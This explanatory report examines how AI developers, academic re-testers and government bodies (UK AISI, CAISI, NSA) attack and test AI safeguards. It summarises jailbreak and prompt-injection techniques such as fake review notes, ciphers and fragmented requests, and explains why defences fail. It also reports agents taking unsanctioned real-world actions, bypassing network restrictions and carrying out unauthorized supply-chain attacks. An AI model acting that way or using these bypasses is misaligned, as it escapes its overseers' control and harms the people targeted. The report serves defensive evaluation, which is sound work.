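The researchers do not consider the problem solved. They trained and tested Gemini 2.5 with the same types of attack, so they could not measure how well it would resist new types. Most of their tests used text, and each attack tried to cause only one unauthorized action. A real attacker could combine several actions or hide instructions in images or audio. The researchers recommend protections at every layer of the system, because training alone cannot prevent every attack.

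The researchers also added a warning after the email or calendar text, telling the model not to reveal private information. In the calendar test, this lowered the success rate of tree search against Gemini 2.0 to 10.8% without any special training. On Gemini 2.5, the rate was 6.2% with the warning and 94.6% without it. In this test, the warning lowered the success rate far more than the training did. But it could also stop Gemini from sharing information when the user wants it to, and the researchers suspect that it would work less well against more complicated attacks.

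### How quickly faults get fixed

There are few public figures on how long it takes to fix a fault once it is found. Google had been attacking successive versions of Gemini since early 2024, and in April 2025 it released the version of Gemini 2.5 that it had trained on the results. More than a year passed between the first attacks and this repair, even though some of the same people worked on both. Part of that time went into developing the attacks, and Google could add protections outside the model in the meantime. Still, a company can often patch ordinary software much faster than it can change how a model behaves.

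Microsoft's 2026 report describes one repair that began with external researchers, who found that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving a record in the main audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security logs, found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw, and fixed it. The account gives no date for the researchers' report or for the fix.

Microsoft's security response centre received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, and over 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Staff classified 28% of the cases as "not a vulnerability". The published breakdown sorts cases by impact, so it does not show how many faults Microsoft fixed.

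Both companies have also published weaknesses that their repairs left open. Microsoft's red team found that role-playing over several messages could get Phi-3.5-MoE, a later model in the Phi family, to produce hate speech, fake news, and violent and sexual content in all four languages the team tried. Anyone can download the model, so Microsoft cannot repair the copies that people already have. Gemini, by contrast, runs on Google's servers, so Google can add protections around it to address the calendar weakness.

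### Does closeness help, or only repeated attack?

Neither company's figures separate the benefit of attackers and defenders working closely together from the benefit of attacking often. A proper comparison would give two equally skilled groups of attackers, one inside the company and one outside, the same budget to attack the same model. Defenders would get the same number of chances to repair the model after each group's attacks, and a third group would then test both repaired versions. Without such a comparison, the 75% at Microsoft and the 47 points at Google show that each programme as a whole probably helped, but not which part mattered. The two figures also measure different harms, so Google's smaller number does not mean its closer arrangement worked less well.

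Attacking a model repeatedly does not seem to be enough alone to make it resistant. Google's researchers reported that Gemini's general abilities had improved dramatically since early 2024 but that its resistance to these attacks had not kept pace. The clear improvement came after they trained it on the attacks. Microsoft believes that several rounds of repair dealt with many more risks than one round would have, but it published results only for the beginning and end of the process.

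Working inside Google may have helped more with fixing Gemini than with attacking it. Two of the three main attack methods used the probabilities that Gemini assigned to possible answers, which outsiders often cannot see. But the third, tree search, needed only the answers and was the most successful against Gemini 2.5, so an outsider with ordinary access could probably have found the same weakness. Insiders were better placed to turn thousands of attacks into training examples and get Google to use them. An outside firm could also supply such examples, but they would help only if someone at Google agreed to train on them.

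There is also some evidence that outside attackers notice weaknesses that a defence's users may miss. Google's researchers tested a version of "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text to stop a model from obeying it, and found it only marginally successful on Gemini 2.0, even before the attackers adapted to it. Microsoft lists spotlighting among its own protections in 2026. It combines spotlighting with other measures and may have improved it, so the result does not show that Microsoft's products are unsafe, but it gives the company's red team something specific to check.

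Microsoft argued in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (July 2026) that many of the most dangerous failures require knowledge of particular subjects, languages or regions that no single internal team can fully reproduce. It announced funding for 18 university laboratories and a network of outside specialists. Over the previous year, it had also hired or worked with ten firms that do general red-teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialize in areas such as biological and cyber weapons.

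## Defences tested by the people who built them

The closest combination of attack and defence is one researcher who designs a defence and then attacks it. It is also the easiest to check, because other researchers attacked published defences in three large studies, and readers can compare their findings with the designers' own. The outside researchers broke 32 of the 34 defences at least partly.

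### Image classifiers in 2018 and 2020

The two older studies concern programs that recognize objects in pictures. These programs can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered pictures adversarial examples, and they judge a defence by the share of them that the program still labels correctly.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. They broke six completely and one partly. The designers of a defence that cleaned up each picture before labelling it had reported 46% accuracy under attack, but the outside researchers reduced this to 9%. They also reduced accuracy to zero for two other defences, from 32.8% for one that resized pictures at random and from over 60% for one that transformed pictures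 in other ways.

These failures had a common cause. An attacker usually searches for a harmful change step by step, using the gradient to calculate which small changes would most increase the program's error. Seven of the nine defences disrupted this calculation, so the designers' searches failed. But the harmful pictures still existed, and the outsiders found other ways to search for them.

Both defences that held up relied on training the program on adversarial examples. The better known one came from a team that included Aleksander Mądry, who was later on OpenAI's Preparedness team. The outsiders could not get its accuracy below 47%, which was consistent with the team's claim. The other defence's designers had claimed only 16%, and the outsiders measured 15%. So people can test their own work accurately. Mądry's team had run all the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend for spotting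 a disrupted gradient.

Almost no designers tried adaptive attacks on their own defences in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from three leading conferences to see whether this had helped. They broke all thirteen and reduced most to the accuracy of an undefended model. Their attacks were simpler than the designers' own and used only well-known tools, so better technology does not explain the difference in results.

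### Language models in 2025

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) did the same for twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but the outsiders' attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

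| Defence | How it works | Success rate in weaker tests | Success rate of outsiders' attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from a simple task | Near zero | Every case |

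The 1% figures come from the outsiders' own run of a standard set of attacks, and the other figures in that column were reported earlier. PIGuard, a filter that looks for hidden instructions, did best of the twelve, but 71% of attacks got past it. Another defence, MELON, let through 76% of attacks when the attacker did not know how it worked and 95% when the attacker did.

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and they found weaknesses that other methods had missed, as did the outsiders Anthropic paid to attack its classifiers. On a selected group of tasks, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants together beat every task.

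Two of the lead researchers had worked on defences that the team broke. Chawin Sitawarin had co-authored StruQ, which failed in every case the team tried, and Sander Schulhoff had published an account of prompt sandwiching. This time they were working with new colleagues on a paper intended to break defences. This suggests that an attacker's goal and resources may matter more than whether the attacker built the defence.

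There are some reasons to discount the outsiders' results. In the 2025 study they used a great deal of computing power and an attacking model with no safety training, which a university group might not have. They tested whether a defence could fail and did not measure how much effort an ordinary criminal would need to break it. They acknowledge that a filter that fails against them may still stop a casual attacker. Researchers who re-test defences also have an interest in the outcome, because a paper reporting twelve broken defences attracts more attention than one confirming that they work.

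The 2018 study is the least open to this last objection, since it covered every defence at the conference that was said to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the system but had no mathematical proof of this. The other two teams chose defences that illustrated different ideas, so their perfect records show that the problem was widespread but not how often defences fail in general.

### Results from 2026

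Researchers have not clearly solved the problem since. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports another re-test of defences, including PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. On one small model, the most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7% of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack worked 41.8% of the time. On a second model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These rates are lower than those from 2025, but the models and attackers were different, so the drop does not show that defences have improved. The researchers were also promoting their own defence, which gave them a reason to want the others to look weak.

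Some newer defences work outside the model and limit what an agent can do, whatever text it has read. For example, a fixed rule might stop an agent from emailing a stranger even if the model follows a hidden instruction to do so. This seems promising because injected text can't change the rule. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) treats it as unknown whether such defences would withstand a strong adaptive attack, and proposes a standard test in which the attacker knows the rules.

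Training on adversarial examples is still the most robust defence for images, eight years after it survived the first re-test. But it works poorly for large models and makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no current defence combines practical robustness, provable guarantees and scalability.

### Why designers overrate their own defences

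One cause is that designers stop attacking when a defence seems to hold. They repair each hole they find and test again, so the paper reports the round in which the attacks failed. An outsider whose attack fails keeps trying, because a failed attack is not a result for them. The designers of the random-resizing defence in the 2018 study considered a stronger attack but dismissed it as "computationally impossible", and the outsiders carried it out.

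Testers who stop an attack early can considerably overestimate a defence. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model against the strongest attacker, which was also Gemini 4 Argon. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could make 150 queries, but only 66% at the maximum budget.

Designers also tend to choose attacks that suit their defence. Tramèr and colleagues found that designers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out how to adapt it to their own. One team in the 2018 study developed its own attack alongside its defence, which recoded the colours of each picture. The team trained the program to resist that attack and reported 80% accuracy against it. Accuracy was only 30% against the outsiders' attack, which was worse than the same kind of training achieved without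 the recoding.

Publication probably adds to the problem. If two teams have equally good defences, the team that tests less thoroughly will report the better number, and reviewers may prefer its paper. Over many papers, this would fill the literature with overrated defences even if nobody cheated. However, none of the three studies measured this effect, and conferences sometimes accept modest results, such as the defence with 16% accuracy.

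The people who built these defences showed little sign of bad faith. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before publishing. Twelve teams accepted that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Every team had released its code or provided it on request, which someone hiding a weakness would be unlikely to do. Google's researchers were also open about the limits of Gemini's training.

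*RAISED* (2026) is a good example of restraint. It trained models to resist fixed prompt injections, then tried an existing tool for adaptive attacks. For most combinations of model and defence, the tool never had a single success to learn from. This could have been presented as near-perfect robustness, but the paper left it out of its results because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

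### What 300 failed attacks can show

Suppose a designer tries 300 attacks and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of all 300 failing would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. At 2%, it would be about 0.2%. The designer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. When no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately this upper limit.

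This calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that future attacks will resemble them. If the designer drew the 300 attacks at random from a large collection of last year's jailbreaks, the result gives an upper limit on how many of last year's jailbreaks would work, but it doesn't cover new ones written next week.

In an invented example, a defence blocks every request in the collection but always fails when a request is written as a legal contract. The collection has no contracts, so the designer records 300 failed attacks. An attacker tries a few dozen formats, notices that the model's refusals are weaker for contracts, and concentrates on those, soon succeeding every time. The designer's figure of under 1% is still correct for the collection, but it is useless for predicting this attacker's success. MetaSecAlign's real results have the same pattern, with fixed attacks succeeding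 2% of the time and adaptive ones 96%.

A larger test with a better attacker is more convincing. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds while trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter in separate software, which checked each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The rule of three, a statistical shortcut, would put the success rate below 0.02%.

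This is good evidence for the filter, but the 0.02% is not a real limit, because the attacks built on one another and all came from the same system. The filter's task was also probably easier than that of most safeguards, because the people who set it up could know exactly which secrets to look for. A filter for dangerous advice has to recognize ideas that can take many forms.

### Guards who saw the test in advance

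The designers of these defences had reputations at stake, while Wackenhut, an American security company, had contracts to protect. It guarded the Y-12 National Security Complex in Tennessee, which makes nuclear weapons components and stores enriched uranium. Live mock attacks there cost $50,000 to $85,000 each, so the site relied on computer simulations and used a few live tests to check them. For a test in June 2003, the simulations predicted that the guards would decisively lose two of the four attacks. The guards won all four, which made the site manager suspicious.

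The U.S. Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) reports that two of the guards taking part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before the test. They denied that this had affected their actions, but the inspectors concluded that nobody should rely on the results.

The inspectors also interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described improper behaviour going back to the mid-1980s, under a series of contractors. They said managers had told guards which building and wall the attackers would target, and some guards had put tape, mud or Vaseline over the sensors that register simulated gunshots to avoid being counted as killed. The inspectors found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it.

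Witnesses named two Wackenhut employees, who denied leaking anything. They said the company trained its guards to defend the most vulnerable places, which were also the places the tests targeted, so a colleague could mistake ordinary preparation for a leak. Their explanation is plausible, and AI developers face a similar problem because training a model against likely attacks can look much like training it for the test.

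Wackenhut's staff had also helped plan the tests that its guards would take. The inspector general asked the department to reconsider this practice, control information more strictly and take the findings into account when setting the company's fee. The agency that runs Y-12 agreed. By November 2025 the department's own assessment office had a team of mock attackers, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Composite Adversary Team Program Manual* (2025). The department may have set up the team for reasons other than the inspector general's request.

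### Guards who supplied the attackers

In June 2004, five months after the Y-12 report, the nuclear industry's trade association hired Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers for tests at commercial power plants. Wackenhut guarded about half of those plants. The watchdog group POGO wrote to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates the plants, that it was "shocked". At a House hearing that September, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and members of both parties questioned the contract, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Wackenhut's Nuclear Security Contract Questioned by Members of Congress, GAO*. That account comes from a union in a dispute with the company.

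Wackenhut replied that there was no conflict because the NRC controlled and graded the tests. It added that any security company with the right experience would face the same suspicion. In CorpWatch's *Conflict of interest may hurt nuke security*, a spokesman for the industry's trade association challenged anyone to put together a better team than the new one. The NRC (2004) defended the choice by arguing that a company familiar with nuclear plants would make a more knowledgeable adversary, which is the usual argument for a combined mandate.

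The earlier arrangement had arguably been worse, since plants had sometimes used their own guards as the attackers. To separate the two roles, the trade association promised three things:

- The manager of the attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive instead of to the head of its nuclear guards.
- The attackers would come from all nuclear sites, including those that competitors guarded.
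- No attacker would take part in a test at their own site.

The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006) calls these steps reasonable but notes that the promises were voluntary and the NRC could not enforce them. The association could check the second and third promises against the team's roster, but it had to take the chief executive's word on the first. Nobody could guarantee that Wackenhut's two divisions did not share information, but the inspectors thought NRC staff watching the tests would probably notice if something was wrong.

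By then, Congress had required the NRC to reduce any conflict of interest that could influence a mock attack, but the law, the U.S. Code's *Security evaluations* (2005), lets the NRC decide what is necessary. Wackenhut kept the job of managing the attackers. The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*, archived in October 2012, still names it in that role and says the NRC requires a clear separation between the attackers and the guards.

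The public evidence does not show that Wackenhut's attackers went easy on anyone. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) reports that the tests had improved significantly, with more frequent inspections and better equipment. At one unnamed site, attackers got inside the protected area in all three mock attacks, and the owner spent $37 million on security over the next six months. GAO did see information leak during a safety check before one attack, when a site employee made gestures that may have shown the guards which targets to expect. Because that leak came from the plant's side, it could have happened whoever supplied the attackers.

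Y-12 had another leak in August 2012, when an independent Energy Department office came to test the guards' knowledge after a security breach. The department had emailed the test and its answers to the site's main contractor, which forwarded them to a manager at the guard company, by then called WSI Oak Ridge. *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* reports that the test reached shift captains and their subordinates, who treated it as a "training aid". Supervisors said they had not noticed a heading that identified it as the test key. The inspector general did not believe them, according to Oak Ridge Today, but could not disprove the employees' claim that nobody had meant to cheat.

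## Government bodies that test AI models

A government body that tests AI models has no model to sell, so it lacks the most obvious reason to go easy on one. Guard companies and the designers of defences, by contrast, both had something to lose if a test went badly. A government body may still combine attack and defence, because the staff who break a developer's safeguards often advise on how to fix them. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart at NIST work this way, and neither has any use for a successful attack beyond reporting it. The NSA is a harder case because it breaks into foreign networks, so a model that is good at hacking is both a danger it has to assess and a tool it might want.

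### Britain's AI Security Institute

The institute's Red Team does most of the attacking. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a job advert, divides it into three sub-teams:

- The Misuse sub-team attacks the safeguards that are meant to stop malicious users, and builds tools that automate such attacks.
- The Control sub-team attacks measures that are meant to contain a model that is itself misbehaving. It then works with the developers to strengthen them.
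- The Alignment sub-team looks for models that deceive people, sabotage research or try to copy themselves out of a developer's systems. It also helps developers improve their training and monitoring.

Other teams specialize by subject and measure dangerous capabilities. The AI Security Institute's Chem Bio team combines offensive and defensive mandates, studying both how far models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology and how well technical safeguards reduce that risk.

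The AI Security Institute has recently begun to do more design work. A new team, Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations, will work out how AI agents could cause harm and identify practical protections. The institute wants the team to focus on measures that the British government is well placed to carry out, and to work closely with the red teams. The institute is also putting together more than £15 million in grants for outside research on solutions.

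The AI Security Institute gives its findings to developers, British officials and allied governments to "inform" their decisions, but it cannot block a release. On 28 September 2026 it published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI had rated Critical for hacking and released 25 days earlier. In simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people build into their own, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The institute may have told OpenAI before publishing the evaluation, but the decision to release the model was OpenAI's.

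One advantage of having no say over releases is that a tester has no earlier approval to defend when it publishes an unwelcome result. The institute's staff, for example, had never approved Astra when they published theirs about it.

A government body that tests AI models can still cause accidents. During the institute's cyber tests, its own agents took unsanctioned action against real targets. The institute then changed how it secures its evaluations, and acknowledged in its 1 October update that work remained.

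### The American center at NIST

The American body began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (NIST, 2025). NIST now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI in general.

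NIST describes the center by its tasks rather than its teams. On the offensive side, CAISI leads unclassified evaluations of what models could contribute to cyber, biological and chemical attacks. It also looks for back doors in models from rival countries. On the defensive side, it writes guidelines for making AI systems more secure and helps industry develop voluntary standards. One draft, open for comment until February 2027, covers how to evaluate "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

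CAISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers and cannot stop a release. It reached agreements with more companies in May 2026, and ABC 17 News reported that its director, Chris Fall, said these would help it expand its work "in the public interest". Its reviews could still affect when and how a model reaches the public, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*.

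The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has a conflict of interest unrelated to attack work. NIST also expects it to represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. If CAISI reported that an American model was dangerous, a foreign regulator could use the report to argue for such regulation. No public evidence shows that this conflict has led CAISI to soften a result.

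What the center may publish is a greater concern. In June 2026 Senator Ted Budd wrote to the administration about reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings on frontier models (U.S. Senate, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). The center later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, so any such order did not cover everything. But if the center published only on foreign models, Americans would learn little about the models they use most.

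### How the two institutes tested Anthropic's safeguards

The most detailed account of this work is Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Over about a year, both institutes attacked several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that check a user's prompts and the model's answers. They tested the filters on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release and kept finding weaknesses afterwards.

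| What the government testers found | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| A false note that a person had already reviewed the content could get it past the classifiers | Patched the weakness |
| A universal jailbreak disguised harmful exchanges by encoding them | Redesigned the structure of the safeguards |
| Ciphers and substituted characters hid harmful requests | Improved the detection of disguised content |
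| Harmful text got through in harmless-looking fragments | Adjusted the filters |
| An automated system refined a weak jailbreak until it became universal | Was still using the result to improve the safeguards in September 2025 |

The second finding was probably the most useful. Anthropic concluded that a whole class of attacks would work for the same reason, rather than just blocking that jailbreak and waiting for the next one. Its next generation of classifiers, in January 2026, also dealt with fragmented and disguised requests. The institutes may not deserve all the credit, since other attackers may have found the same weaknesses.

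The testers needed a lot of help from Anthropic:

- It gave them prototypes of safeguards that were not yet in use, so that they could find faults before customers depended on them.
- It supplied a range of models, from completely unprotected to fully protected. The testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones.
- It shared documents on how the safeguards worked, which weaknesses it already knew about and exactly which requests its rules prohibited.
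- It let them see the classifiers' scores, which show how suspicious each message looks.

With the scores, a tester can see that one wording scores slightly lower than another and keep revising in that direction, whereas an ordinary attacker learns only whether an attempt worked.

The testers' failure to break the safeguards is more reassuring when they have this much access, but their success is harder to interpret, because a criminal without the scores or the documents might never have found the same attack. Anthropic did not publish how long each attack took or whether the testers could have succeeded with less access.

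Anthropic's own staff had all these advantages and still missed the weaknesses. One explanation is that the institutes employ people who know about cyberattacks and intelligence work. Another is that the testers had not designed the filters and had no reason to stop when an attack failed. Published studies of defences show the same pattern. Anthropic's account fits both explanations, but the company benefits from showing that governments have examined its product.

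Government testers may become less independent the longer they work with a company, because when they return to attack a safeguard they helped improve, they are partly testing their own advice. During critical phases, the testers and Anthropic were in contact every day, and the company valued their advice on monitoring and on what evidence it needed. This contact let the testers find complicated weaknesses that a single visit would have missed.

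### The NSA's role in testing

The NSA announced its AI Security Center in 2023. According to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*, the center brought together the agency's existing work on AI security. It was meant to help national security agencies and defence contractors adopt AI safely, partly by developing evaluation methods.

President Biden gave the center a larger testing role in an October 2024 memorandum, archived by The American Presidency Project. The NSA had 120 days to develop fast, classified tests of how much a model could speed up offensive cyber operations if misused. The institute at NIST would run voluntary tests of models before their release and be the government's main contact with developers about dangerous findings. Any agency that tested models for safety had to send the institute its results within 30 days.

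Biden's memorandum also separated two reasons for testing a model. NIST's institute would look for dangers to the public, while agencies that wanted to use a model for national security would evaluate it for that purpose themselves. The NSA had both reasons, so it had to keep them separate internally.

The memorandum required safeguards for chemical and biological tests so that nobody would mistake an evaluation for weapons development. Its paragraph on the NSA's cyber tests contains no such requirement. This may be because the United States has renounced chemical and biological weapons but openly conducts offensive cyber operations.

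President Trump enlarged the NSA's role on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process works roughly as follows:

1. The NSA, the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, in consultation with other officials.
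2. The NSA's director, after consulting others, determines which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building would qualify.
4. If the model does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

The order rules out mandatory licensing, so the NSA cannot block a release either. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that the assessments may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

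Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a developer can decline to hand over its model but cannot decline the label. In a post reported by Breaking Defense (2026), he wrote that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". A developer who knew the benchmark's questions could train a model to pass or fail them, which is a good reason to keep them secret. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from noticing a badly set threshold. The government shares its assessments with developers only "as appropriate", a phrase the order does not define.

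The NSA's director also commands Cyber Command, an arrangement known as the "dual-hat." The officer who decides whether a model is dangerously good at hacking therefore leads both an agency that could use the model for spying and a military command that could use it for attacks.

The NSA's AI Security Center is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* says it is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies, and that it will bring "a hacker mindset to defense". Its future position is uncertain because the autumn's reorganization created separate mission centers for cybersecurity and AI. Joining the cybersecurity center would keep it close to the agency's defenders, while joining the AI center might put it beside people who adapt models for intelligence work.

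In October 2026 the center issued guidance with CAISSI, CISA and others on accidents during AI training and testing. The NSA (2026) describes ten practices for preparing for, recognizing, containing and reporting "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant real-world actions that its user did not intend. For example, an agent might bypass network restrictions, move sensitive data or exploit a flaw to enter another system. All three happened in the Hugging Face incident.

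People whose job is to break into networks are well placed to write such advice, and anyone can read it and disagree with it. The NSA could have hidden a weakness in the mathematics of its suspect random-number generator, but hiding one in plain instructions on whom to alert and when to disconnect a machine would be much harder. Following the instructions is voluntary, however.

### Reported use of Mythos for attack

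The NSA had access to one of the most capable hacking models before Trump signed his order. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* reported in April 2026 that the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but the civilian defenders at CISA did not.

The NSA first used Mythos for defence, starting with its own systems and then looking for flaws in Microsoft's, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. In early June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was also using the model for offensive operations, with help from about six Anthropic engineers inside the agency. Sources told the newspaper that Mythos would be useful for getting into networks in countries like China or Iran. Paganini (2026) noted in *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos*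 that the engineers might be taking part in live operations or only setting up and adapting the model.

Neither Anthropic nor the NSA had publicly confirmed the arrangement, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026). Many outlets carried the story, but they were repeating one newspaper's anonymous sources, so the number of articles adds little evidence. Officials have been more willing to discuss defensive work. Later in June, a US official said Mythos had found flaws in classified government systems during a red-team test (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*).

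In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference that the agency wanted access to "all the models" and intended to use that access (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). He may not have been referring to hacking, because the agency uses AI for many kinds of work. But he was discussing a programme for testing models, and he used to be technical director of the NSA's best-known hacking unit, so a developer could reasonably ask what use he had in mind.

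The developer's own terms are one safeguard that could limit such use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*, Anthropic tried to restrict the use of Claude for mass surveillance and autonomous drones, and the Pentagon responded by classifying the company as a "supply chain risk". A targeted hack of a foreign ministry would not obviously violate either restriction.

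The second is the executive order, which sets requirements on confidentiality, security, insider risk and use for the government's early access to models. An agreement could therefore forbid the NSA from spying with a model it received for testing. It is not public whether any agreement does so. Tucker (2026), in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, reported in August that many details of the process remained confidential.

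### When the tester wants the tool

A developer that tests its own model may want it to look safe. The NSA might instead prefer to set the threshold low, because it gets early access to a model that crosses the threshold if the developer agrees. It also has little reason to oppose strong safeguards on the public version, which would keep hacking tools from its adversaries while the agency negotiated for a version with fewer restrictions.

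The conflict is sharper over weaknesses in the models themselves. Suppose NSA testers discover a hidden instruction that makes a popular American assistant reveal its user's files. They could tell the developer, which could then protect everyone who uses the assistant, or keep quiet so that the agency could use the trick on a foreign official. A similar choice arises whenever a model finds a flaw in ordinary software. Under the same order, the NSA helps run a clearinghouse that finds such flaws and coordinates patches, although its hackers might want some left unpatched. The equities process is meant to settle these choices.

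Moving the benchmark to NIST would not necessarily keep models out of the NSA's offensive work. The NSA reportedly got Mythos as one of the first members of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had set up for defenders. If the Financial Times is right, the NSA got the model as Anthropic's customer and turned it from defence to attack before the new testing programme existed. Anthropic's safeguards and red-teaming teams could not have prevented this unless the company's leaders had been willing to refuse the NSA.

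Leaving the NSA out also has a drawback, because its staff know which intrusion techniques are difficult and which defences real targets use, and much of this knowledge is secret. A civilian tester without it might overrate an attack that professionals consider routine or miss one that they would find alarming.

A reasonable compromise would let the NSA supply the classified expertise while a civilian body decides how to rate a model and informs its developer. Biden's 2024 memorandum partly did this by making NIST's institute the main contact. Trump's order instead has the NSA's director rate models, and the designers of the process consult NIST among other bodies. The NSA might still withhold a finding from the civilian body, so the compromise would work only if the NSA had a duty to share its findings, such as the 30-day rule of 2024.

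### Access and staff

All three bodies rely on developers for access to unreleased models. A developer that disliked an institute's findings could offer less access next time, perhaps by withholding models without safeguards or classifier scores. The institute could still publish a report, but the test behind it would be weaker. No public case shows a developer doing this, but testers who anticipate the risk could soften their reports without being asked.

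Government decisions can also cut off an agency's access. In June 2026, parts of the NSA lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, after the White House imposed limits, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026). An agency with several suppliers is less vulnerable to losing access this way. Cyber Command's chief AI officer told Axios that the command was building systems that let its operators switch between models, including Chinese ones.

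Testers do not need permission to examine open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that the White House told major developers in August that its voluntary testing programme would leave them out. CAISSI can still examine open-weight models separately, as it did with GLM-5.2. But if people have already downloaded a model, testers can do little more than warn them about it.

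A law could make government testers less dependent on developers' goodwill. Some legislators want a firmer basis for this work, and a bill published by Senator Mark Warner's office in July includes a section on testing models "prior to public release" (U.S. Senate, 2026). Compulsory access might still be worse than voluntary access in some respects, because a developer can obey an order to hand over a model without answering questions every day or explaining where its safeguards are weak.

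Public testers also compete with developers for staff. Britain's institute offers £65,000 to £145,000, and almost half of the top figure is a technical allowance added to a civil service salary. It also takes people on secondment, and some of its senior staff came from the industry, including Geoffrey Irving, who advises its new mitigations team and previously worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The American government has had trouble hiring cyber specialists. Its Tech Force, launched in December 2025 to recruit technologists, had brought in only 10 people by June 2026, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

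The movement of staff between companies and the institute helps testing, because people who have built a company's safeguards know where to look for weaknesses. But a tester may also be examining a former colleague's work or hoping to work for the company later. The institute's critical report on Astra suggests that such ties do not always prevent criticism, though outsiders cannot know how many criticisms testers chose not to make.

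Engineers employed by Anthropic reportedly work inside the NSA. If they also explained Mythos to the people who rate its hacking abilities, the NSA would be relying on Anthropic's employees to help judge Anthropic's model. No report has described such an overlap, and the agency could avoid it by keeping its testers away from the engineers who support its operations. But the testers would then lose the help of the people who know the model best, and both institutes found that kind of help very useful when they attacked Anthropic's classifiers.
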